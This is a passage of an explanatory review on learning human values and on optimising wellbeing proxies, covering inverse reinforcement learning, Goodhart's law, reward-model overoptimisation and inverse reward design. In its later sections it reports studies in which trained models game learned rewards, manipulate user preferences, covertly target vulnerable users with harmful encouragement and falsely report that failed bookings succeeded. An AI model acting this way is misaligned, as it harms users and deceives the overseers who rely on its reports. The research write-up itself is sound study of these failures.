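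A similar trick reverses a person's values. Suppose we start with a sensible account of someone, put a minus sign in front of every reward, and have the planner do for each set of rewards what it used to do for their opposites. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a father who loves his children and tries to help them from one who hates them and wants to harm them, but is so bad at it that he always helps them.

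Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include that difference and specify which of their choices were mistakes, which people disagree about.

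The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is one character long and every other account is enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express steps such as "apply the planner" briefly, as ordinary languages can. This is reasonable because a language that made the sensible account short would already contain the answer.

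They leave open the possibility that a machine could learn what people value, but conclude that it would need assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. These "normative assumptions" concern what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Every method that learns values from behaviour relies on an assumption about how the two are connected. Nobody has a perfect model of human decisions, so it matters a great deal how much damage a small error in that assumption does.

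A machine that infers a person's values from their behaviour can, in the worst case, go badly wrong because of a small mistake about how that person plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied planners that discount the future, which means they give less weight to later rewards. They measured the error in the learned values on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for opposites. If the machine is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5. At 0.5, the learned values have almost nothing to do with the real ones.

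People with different values can behave identically because some rewards cancel out. Imagine two women who both value a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today. They have the same values, except that one of them also gains 90 points whenever she enters a certain room and loses 100 when she leaves the next day. For her, 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the room doesn't affect her choices and the women behave identically. If she valued tomorrow's reward at 91%, however, she would lose one point overall by entering the room, or 1,000 points if the amounts were 90,000 and 100,000. A machine that assumes 91% will learn the same values for both women because their behaviour is the same. But at 91% their values are very different, so the machine must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

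Few people have values like hers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that tiny errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the learned values, but their proof needed a contrived person who departs from the assumed planner at exactly the actions the machine has observed. They also proved that, under less extreme conditions, the average error in the values grows at most in proportion to the error in the planner. One condition is, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes people less likely to choose it. Another is that, given the right planner, only one reward function would fit the behaviour. This second condition excludes cases like the two women, which is largely why the two papers reach such different conclusions.

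Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing computer game. The machine had to infer the landing pad's location from how they flew. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, which misled a machine that assumed they were near-perfect pilots. Its estimates steadily improved as the researchers made its model of the players more like the real ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the estimates against the pad's actual location, which is harder to do with a person's values.

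Later work helps separate harmless errors from harmful ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a machine misjudges only how noisy someone's choices are, it learns the right values multiplied by a constant, which leaves their ranking intact. The person's other mistakes carry over into what the machine learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that a machine with the wrong planner still arrives at a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own, so the error can't be detected from the calculation itself.

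In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed a machine's estimates of what a person values far more than differences between biases did. For example, a short-sighted simulated person, who can see only a few steps ahead, walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a large one further away. A machine that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

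A machine can also be wrong about what a person's options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she has no real chance to assess a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the machine's beliefs move towards the opposite of what the person values. If it believed that the woman with the violent husband had somewhere else to go, it would conclude that she preferred to stay.

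### Means mistaken for ends

Even a machine that knows someone's options can misunderstand why they chose one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

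RLHF can get people's values wrong because it usually assumes that people comparing short clips of behaviour judge only what happens in each clip, but they also consider where the behaviour is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are one step long and people take this into account, the machine learns how promising each situation is instead of how good it is in itself.

Their simplest example has three situations, and it fits someone who seeks comfort for the sake of rest. A shopkeeper likes a nap after lunch. She draws the curtains and lies down under a blanket, but only in order to fall asleep, and she finds it rather dull to lie there awake. Suppose that a typical cycle, leaving out the night, consists of 15 hours up and about, one hour lying awake and one hour's nap. The machine learns from her choices, with the following result:

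| Situation | What an hour is worth to her | Score the machine learns |
|---|---|---|
| Up and about | 0 | 0 |
| Lying comfortably awake | −1 | 16.8 |
| Napping | +20 | 18.9 |

Lying awake gets a high score because a nap usually follows. If the machine lets her nap and get up as usual, it collects 16.8 + 18.9 points every 17 hours, or about 2.1 an hour. If it keeps her awake under the blanket, it collects 16.8 every hour. It would therefore keep her there, comfortable and bored, which is worth −1 an hour to her, compared with about +1.1 for her usual routine.

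This happens when people can't reach the real goal often but can easily prolong the step before it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a program trained on learned rewards had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on human therapists' sessions. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then gradually extend the time. The machine might learn to value the one-minute successes and keep producing them, since a cured patient would need no more sessions.

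The proof covers only the three-situation example. With longer clips, the machine learns a mixture of how good and how promising each situation is. But in that example, even a small weight on how promising a situation is can be enough to cause the failure, if the real goal is valuable enough and rare enough. A company would probably notice a therapist that never cured anyone and fix it. Marklund and colleagues worry that the machine would then pursue another means, which the company would also have to discover.

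### People whose answers change

These methods also usually assume that a person's values stay the same while the machine learns them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) tested how stable people's answers are by asking them which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years a transplant would give them. The study analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session.

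On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it more often when they found the choice difficult. The researchers then trained models to predict the answers, and compared people whose answers and decision rules both shifted a lot with people for whom neither did. The average error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, depending on the type of model. In three of four tests, predictions for that group also got worse as time passed after training.

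Some people took fewer facts about the patients into account in later sessions. A machine should give more weight to their earlier answers if they were tired, but to their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

The formula used in RLHF does not distinguish changing one's mind from being indifferent. Suppose one woman picks patient A the first five times, thinks it over, and picks patient B the next five times. Another has no view and picks at random, choosing each patient five times. If a machine pools each woman's answers, it calculates that the difference in value between the patients is zero for both women, and treats them both as indifferent.

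These were choices about imaginary strangers, and some were designed to be harder than others, so the figures don't show how stable people's preferences about their own lives are. A preference for tea over coffee is probably steadier. But deciding whether to move abroad or have another child may be at least as hard as the kidney question, and two weeks is a short time for values to change.

People also change what they do because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who makes fewer mistakes over time, so that on average they end up doing about as well as possible. In general, this person's behaviour reveals only which action they like best in each situation, not how the other actions compare. A machine might learn that a man's favourite way to spend an evening is playing the piano, but not what he would like to do if the piano broke.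 Stronger assumptions give better results. If the learner is noisily rational, for instance, the error has a known limit. But the paper points out that perfect noisy rationality requires people to estimate the value of every option correctly, which real people can't do.

### How people understand one another

Yet people infer each other's values every day. When a man runs for a train and misses it, nobody watching concludes that he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Because their theorem also applies to human observers, they conclude that people who agree about what someone wants must share normative assumptions that go beyond what they have observed. A machine could use the same assumptions.

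Some evidence suggests that people start with expectations about what others value. In one experiment in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. Their predictions fitted a model that starts with an idea of what others are likely to value and adjusts it after each choice. This model did better than one that sorts others into a few types.

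Machines can also learn many of these shared assumptions from what people write. A language model can explain why the man on the platform is disappointed. This makes the reply much more practical than it was in 2017, when a programmer might have had to write the assumptions down. It doesn't refute the theorem, because people's remarks about one another are behaviour too, and somebody has to decide that they are a good guide to what people value.

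The reply works only where people share the same judgements, and it assumes that those judgements are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Few people would disagree about the missed train. But if a woman works 80 hours a week and hardly sees her friends, one observer may think she is ambitious and another may think she is making a mistake she will regret.

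### Combining different kinds of evidence

A machine could use evidence besides the piano player's choices, such as what he says, how he feels after practising and whether he pays for lessons in advance. Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data, and cite earlier work in which observations from several environments narrowed down the possible rewards.

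In an example with invented numbers, the machine starts with a 50% chance that the man values practice but is short-sighted and a 50% chance that he doesn't care about the piano. It estimates that he would have an 80% chance of paying for lessons in advance in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. When he pays, the odds that he values practice rise to 4 to 1. Then he says he wishes he had practised last night. If the machine estimates that this remark is twice as likely from a man who values practice, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

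The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If he paid for the lessons and expressed regret only because his mother always wanted a pianist in the family, the machine has counted her influence twice. The percentages also come from assumptions about how people with different values behave, so the machine has used several planners where it previously used one. His remark is also behaviour, and it could come from someone who says what others want to hear.

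Still, different kinds of evidence often go wrong in different ways. Short-sightedness affects what he does tonight more than what he arranges for March, and politeness affects what he says more than what he does alone. When sources with different weaknesses agree, a mistake about any one planner matters less. When they disagree, the machine at least has a sign that one of its assumptions is wrong. (It could then act cautiously instead of picking one explanation, an option that a later section discusses.)

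### Learning the biases from data

If choosing the right planner is so hard, a machine could try to learn it along with the values. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some were fully rational, some were short-sighted or over-confident, and some also made random slips. The researchers gave a neural network 8,000 examples of behaviour and measured how much reward a machine would collect for the agents if it acted on the values the network had learned:

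| What the learner assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agents are fully rational | 67% |
| The agents are noisily rational | 80% |
| The agents are close to rational, and their biases can be learned from there | 86% |
| The true rewards are known for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 90% |
| Neither a rational starting point nor any known rewards | 3% |

Learning the agents' biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the learner had extra help. When the agents were fully rational, the learner without that help predicted 72% of their moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the learner that started by assuming the agents were nearly rational. Yet it had learned almost nothing about what the agents were trying to get, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

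The successful methods assume that an agent has the same biases in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different areas. For example, someone who puts off practising the piano may save carefully for a pension. The experiment was also entirely simulated, and using a neural network as the planner reduced accuracy somewhat.

Some recent methods build in more knowledge of particular biases. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory, which might fit a man who forgets that he meant to practise. It assumes that the machine knows how the environment works, and it uses a model of memory that it describes as too simple for realistic people. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that the framing of a question or an irrelevant extra option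 can distort raters' judgements in RLHF. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to comparisons in which bias is likely. This should help if raters judge most of the other comparisons well, but the machine needs a way to recognise the biased ones, so someone has to decide what an unbiased judgement looks like.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. They train it on examples of behaviour for which the true rewards are known. The behaviour can be clumsy, or even a gesture that only indicates what the person wants. They prove that, with enough data, this method works as well as any could. It also came close to the best possible score on a test that Shah and colleagues had developed.

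The method requires people to behave the same way when the machine is in use as they did in the examples. It also requires the true rewards for those examples, which are easy to supply for a robot arm because the researchers choose where the arm should move an object. To label the piano player's evening, someone would have to know whether practising would have been better for him than watching television, which is what the machine was supposed to find out.

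## What happens when a wellbeing proxy is optimised

A developer who can't tell whether the piano player would have been better off practising than watching television has to give the machine a measurable target instead. Suppose data on thousands of people show that those with more comfort are generally doing better. Those data were collected when no machine was trying to raise people's comfort. Once a machine does try, the connection can weaken or even reverse.

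The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). People now call this Goodhart's law and usually put it more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law does not explain why measures fail. The reason matters because some failures only make a machine less helpful than its score suggests, while others make it harmful.

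### Three ways a measure can fail

The mildest failure is that picking the option with the highest score also selects for errors that inflate the score. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably good, but not as good as their height suggests. Similarly, if a machine predicts how satisfied a woman would be with each of a thousand weekend plans and chooses the one with the highest prediction, it will tend to choose a plan it has overrated.

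Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of this effect when both the real benefits and the errors follow bell curves and are independent of each other. If we measure everything from the average, then:

expected benefit = score × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the real benefits and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a plan that scores ten points above average is really five points above average. A higher score still means a better plan, so the machine never does harm by searching harder.

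The result of optimising a wellbeing proxy depends on how its errors and the true benefits are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. If enormous errors are common enough compared with enormous benefits, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower benefit.

A measure can also fail when the machine leaves the range in which the measure worked, and data from inside that range can't show where it ends. For example, one of Echo-N1's reward models kept giving longer replies higher scores past the point where longer was better.

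Finally, a machine can act on the measure without affecting what it stands for. Happy people laugh more, but a machine that tickled them would raise the amount of laughter without making their lives better. In this case the machine has only mistaken a sign of happiness for a cause. A more capable one might work out how people measure its success and deliberately manipulate the measurement. (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, counts these as separate mechanisms.)

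A proxy can be based on words as well as laughter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model scored higher because it imitated the right vocabulary, but it became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Comfort and mastery

Suppose the piano player has ten free hours a week. He spends c hours on comfort, such as television and hot baths, and m hours on mastery, which for him means practising. His wellbeing is:

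wellbeing = √c + √m, where c + m = 10

The square roots mean that the first hour of either activity does him the most good and each further hour adds less. The machine measures only c.

| Hours of comfort (the proxy) | Hours of mastery | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the machine helps. It moves him from two hours of comfort to five, and his wellbeing rises from 4.24 to 4.47. A researcher who had studied only people like him with two to five hours of comfort would have found that more comfort always went with a better life. But the proxy doubles between five hours and ten, so the machine keeps adding comfort, and his wellbeing falls to 3.16. The tenth hour alone lowers it by 0.84, more than the previous four hours together.

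The numbers are invented, but people may already be making a similar trade with AI. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train models on people's immediate satisfaction, which rewards the models for making things easy, whatever this does to people's skills over time. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI and became more productive at first, but gradually lost expertise. Denton and colleagues do not blame training methods alone, since a hospital that wants faster work could cause the same loss with any convenient tool.

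### When leaving something out is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the piano player's problem. In their model, a person cares about several things and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The designer gives a machine a proxy that includes some of these things but not all, and the machine optimises it indefinitely.

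Their first result is that if the machine settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of it were above that level, the machine could trade a little more of it for something the proxy includes. This is why the piano player ends up with no practice.

How bad that is depends on how low the omitted things can go. The main theorem says that optimisation will eventually push the person's wellbeing below any level we choose to name, however terrible, if two conditions hold:

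1. Changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for every level of wellbeing u, the set of possible states that are at least as good as u is closed and bounded.
2. At least one of the omitted things can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason why the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the value of a little more of each thing, relative to the resources it takes, shrinks towards zero as the person gets more of that thing. They also assume that the values of the different things simply add up, as do the resources they take, and that the resources needed for a little more of something never fall close to zero. The first condition is also necessary, because without it a machine could pursue some incomplete proxy forever without being certain to ruin the person.

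The piano player avoids ruin because his practice cannot fall below zero hours, which keeps his wellbeing at 3.16 or above. He would be in more danger if the machine could pay for his comforts by borrowing in his name and its proxy omitted his savings, because his debt could grow without limit.

The first condition can also fail. If his wellbeing were 2c + m, an hour of comfort would always be worth two hours of practice. The machine would give him ten hours of comfort, and his wellbeing would be 20, the highest it could be, even though the proxy still omits something he cares about.

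Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. They include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the proxy is optimised, total value rises briefly, then falls below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two of the four they choose.

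The theorem describes what eventually happens when a machine has a fixed goal and enough power to pursue it to the limit. It does not cover how long the early improvement lasts, so a developer would need an experiment to find out whether today's chatbot has already passed its best point.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the target stops improving and begins to fall. To observe it directly, a researcher needs to know the true value of every answer, and collecting enough human judgements for this is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a stand-in for people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained much smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against one of the small models and checked the results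 with the gold model.

They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell while the small model's score kept climbing.

The curves followed simple formulas. Write d for the distance between the language model's original behaviour and its optimised behaviour. (Strictly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The change in the gold score is:

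best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit runs out. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and optimising twice that far, to d = α/β, loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

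They attribute most of the eventual fall to answers unlike any the small reward model had learned from. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the fall. To their surprise, a larger language model did not make it worse. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one InstructGPT's developers used, had about the same effect as stopping training early.

The language models in this 2022 study were too weak to manipulate their reward models deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models could.

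A recent experiment used a far larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, to find out how much further a developer can safely go with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the number of answers per prompt, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. They also derived a theoretical law, in which M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer lets the model move from its original behaviour, measured as d²:

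best possible gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

Extra optimisation stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. More data helps, but very slowly. In the simplest form of the law, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the best possible gain by only about 41%.

The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely, even when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

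Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that the benefit is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds of retraining, so going from ten rounds to 100 adds no more than going from one to ten. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later work that also found diminishing gains.

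In both experiments, the gold model stands in for raters' judgements, and neither measured how far those judgements are from what is good for the user. This gap matters most for wellbeing, and more comparisons do not narrow it, because they only bring the proxy closer to the raters' judgements.

### When the machine can change the person

People's judgements change, and a machine that learns from those judgements may be able to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a machine would do if it took this into account.

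In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that plans only one step ahead will leave him alone. Showing him conspiracy theories scores a total of zero over two steps, +100 over three and +800 over ten, so a system that maximises his approval over a long enough period will convert him. This can happen even when his approval is real and the system reads it correctly every time.

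Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens in a broad class of cases. Suppose a machine can permanently move a person from one state of mind to another. If the machine can earn a higher average score in the second state, then changing the person is the best strategy for any machine that looks far enough ahead. This applies to the adaptive preferences discussed earlier, because a person who expects little is easier to please.

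Shortening the system's planning horizon does not solve the problem. A system with a short horizon will choose misleading headlines that get a click now, even if the user then stops trusting its recommendations. A longer horizon discourages such headlines but gives the system a reason to convert Bob.

One could object that the system should respect Bob's original wishes, which is roughly how Hibbard's later design and Sotala's safeguard work. Carroll and colleagues answer with the example of Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that respected his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

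They compare eight possible goals, which differ in whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement the machine follows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It converts Bob, whose later approval outweighs his first objection |
| The person's at the end | It converts Bob even sooner, since his first objection doesn't count |
| The person's at the start | It keeps Derek writing poetry, and it resists any later change of mind |
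| The person's as it would have developed without the machine | It can't help people grow beyond that, and it can still push Derek into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | It chooses the misleading headlines |
| That of one version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose the version, and the machine may still lead the person away from it |
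| That of every version the person could become, none of whom may prefer that the machine had done nothing | It may be able to do nothing at all |

Each goal either permits influence that seems wrong or makes the machine too cautious to be much use. The mathematics is not enough to identify which influence is wrong, because the same numbers can also describe a good change, as when a boy hates his first piano lesson but loves the later ones.

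People change each other all the time, and much of that is welcome. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form many preferences only when they interact with something. They cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had been unsure. On this view, a machine cannot avoid shaping what people want, so the problem is governing how it does so. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants a machine with no influence, but if the machine shapes what people want, their approval is even weaker evidence of wellbeing. As *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, a user's next request to an assistant may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies.

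The month-long trial of warmer and colder models suggests that such changes can happen quickly. Kirk and colleagues found that in the first week, people who discussed personal matters were about four points more comfortable sharing personal information than people who discussed politics. By the fourth week the difference was nine points. The personal group also relied on the AI more, by seven points in the first week and ten in the fourth. Nobody was training the model on these people's reactions, so the trial doesn't show whether a machine would learn to cause such changes.

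### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to exploit its users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round they collected new conversations and trained it again.

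Some of the simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit, some asked whether to try something risky, some asked political questions, and the rest wanted to book a trip with a tool that didn't work. The researchers designed these users so that harmful replies could win good ratings. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the habits and the risks, agree with extreme political views, and tell users that their failed bookings had succeeded.

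Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers repeated the experiment on harmful habits with a mix of users. Most gave harmful encouragement low ratings, and only a few could be led to rate it highly. Even when this smaller group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the users' descriptions hinted that these people were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result was the same without that hint.

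An average would hide this kind of harm. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users raises the wellbeing of 98% of them by 0.05 points and lowers that of the other 2%, or 20 million people, by a whole point. The average rises by 0.029 points, so a company that checked only the average would conclude that the chatbot was good for people.

Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on them as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about its success and started talking people out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

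When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's answer.

The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find users who reward harmful advice, even when they are rare and nobody intends it to. It doesn't establish how many users would reward such advice, because it used no real people and the researchers picked situations in which they expected trouble. Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried training over longer conversations, but the training became unstable, so they could not test the prediction that longer horizons make manipulation worse.

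### How hard is too hard?

Optimising a proxy is often a good idea. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger because InstructGPT's developers had optimised a proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score always rose before it fell, and a developer who stops near the peak keeps the benefit. A developer that optimises too far can also notice and reverse the change, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update.

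Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make wellbeing fall. A proxy that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so a machine can pursue it without limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes this point and cites research that found several patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the options that a search for high scores will find.

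Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more hopeful result. If the proxy contains the things that matter most to a person at present, and the machine wastes nothing, small improvements in the proxy also improve the person's wellbeing. For the piano player with two hours of comfort, a third hour adds 0.32 to his wellbeing, and the lost practice takes away 0.18. Comfort is the right proxy for him until he reaches five hours. Someone who checked on him regularly could change the machine's goal at that point. This works only if the machine moves slowly enough for people to keep up and does not stop them from changing its goal. They also have to know what matters most to him at each stage, and the proxy was supposed to save them much of that work.

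On a more pessimistic view, only a perfect proxy would be safe with a very powerful machine. Yudkowsky claims that value is "fragile", meaning that a future can lose almost all its worth if the machine that shapes it lacks just one part of human values. He suggests that a future guided by human values without boredom might consist of one ideal experience repeated forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning in an essay from his series on otherness and control. As with the smiling faces, two goals that agree about every ordinary situation may conflict across the far larger range of options that a powerful machine searches. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal could then be no better, by the right goal, than one picked at random.

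Carlsmith calls this far from airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference. Each removes something important altogether, such as boredom, contact with reality or consciousness.

In the piano player's case, leaving out part of wellbeing does much more harm than getting the balance somewhat wrong. If the machine includes both comfort and mastery but gives comfort 20% too much weight, it maximises 1.2√c + √m. He then gets about 5.9 hours of comfort and a wellbeing of 4.45, almost the same as the best possible 4.47. Even if it gives comfort twice the proper weight, his wellbeing is 4.24, no worse than when he started. If it leaves mastery out altogether, his wellbeing falls to 3.16.

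Someone who thinks value is fragile can answer that the man has only ten hours to divide, while a powerful machine could invent options that nobody has considered. A small error in defining comfort might matter a great deal if the machine could redesign his brain.

Carlsmith also notes that people's values differ from one another's, and that the argument includes no threshold below which a difference is safe. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endless bliss in experience machines, which Yudkowsky thinks would be almost worthless. If any difference is dangerous, most people would be as dangerous to one another as a badly designed machine, given the same power. Carlsmith expects that many people would do much better than that, but no one has ever had enough power to test this.

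## What a value learner could aim at instead

The machine that gave the piano player ten hours of comfort a week could have treated its designer's measure as a clue to what the designer wanted, rather than as its whole goal. Researchers have worked this idea out in some detail. Others propose collecting people's judgements later, aiming at wellbeing directly, or no longer using preferences as the target.

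### Treating the measure as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on dirt and grass, the only terrain she has in mind. Later the robot comes across lava. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows it literally may drive in.

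Their robot asks why Alice would have written that function. She chose it because it led to good behaviour in the places she was thinking of. A function that also penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour there, since there was no lava, so the robot treats the two functions as equally likely to be what she meant. In symbols, if w is a candidate for the true reward function:

P(w, given what she wrote) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × S(w)) / Z(w)

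P(w) is how plausible candidate w was beforehand. S(w) is the score that w gives to the behaviour her function produces in the places she had in mind. The number β represents how good the robot assumes she is at writing reward functions, and Z(w) keeps a candidate from being rated likely just because it scores everything highly. The robot then picks the route with the highest worst-case score across the likely candidates.

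In simulations, robots that reasoned this way drove into lava much less often than robots that took the reward function literally. They avoided it even when they had no lava detector, only raw sensor readings that looked unfamiliar. The method worked less well when a classifier had already sorted every patch of ground into one of the types Alice knew.

The same reasoning would have helped the piano player. Suppose the designer who chose comfort as the measure had only seen people with two to five hours of comfort a week. Moving him from two hours to five is an improvement whether only comfort matters or comfort and mastery both do. The machine can rule out that only mastery matters, because the designer's measure would then have done harm in the cases the designer had seen. The table gives his gain over his starting point of two hours, using the earlier formula for his wellbeing.

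| Hours of comfort | Gain if only comfort matters | Gain if both matter | The less favourable of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.82 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| 8 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +1.75 | −1.08 | −1.08 |

A cautious machine stops at five hours, which is the best he can do. It needs the starting point for comparison because reward functions have no natural zero, and adding a constant to one could change which looks least favourable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several points of comparison and found that the choice made a substantial difference.

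The machine succeeds here because the right answer was among the candidates it considered. If nobody had thought to include mastery, it would have gone to ten hours without hesitating. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The researchers expect that robots will need to ask their designers questions.

### Machines that know they don't know

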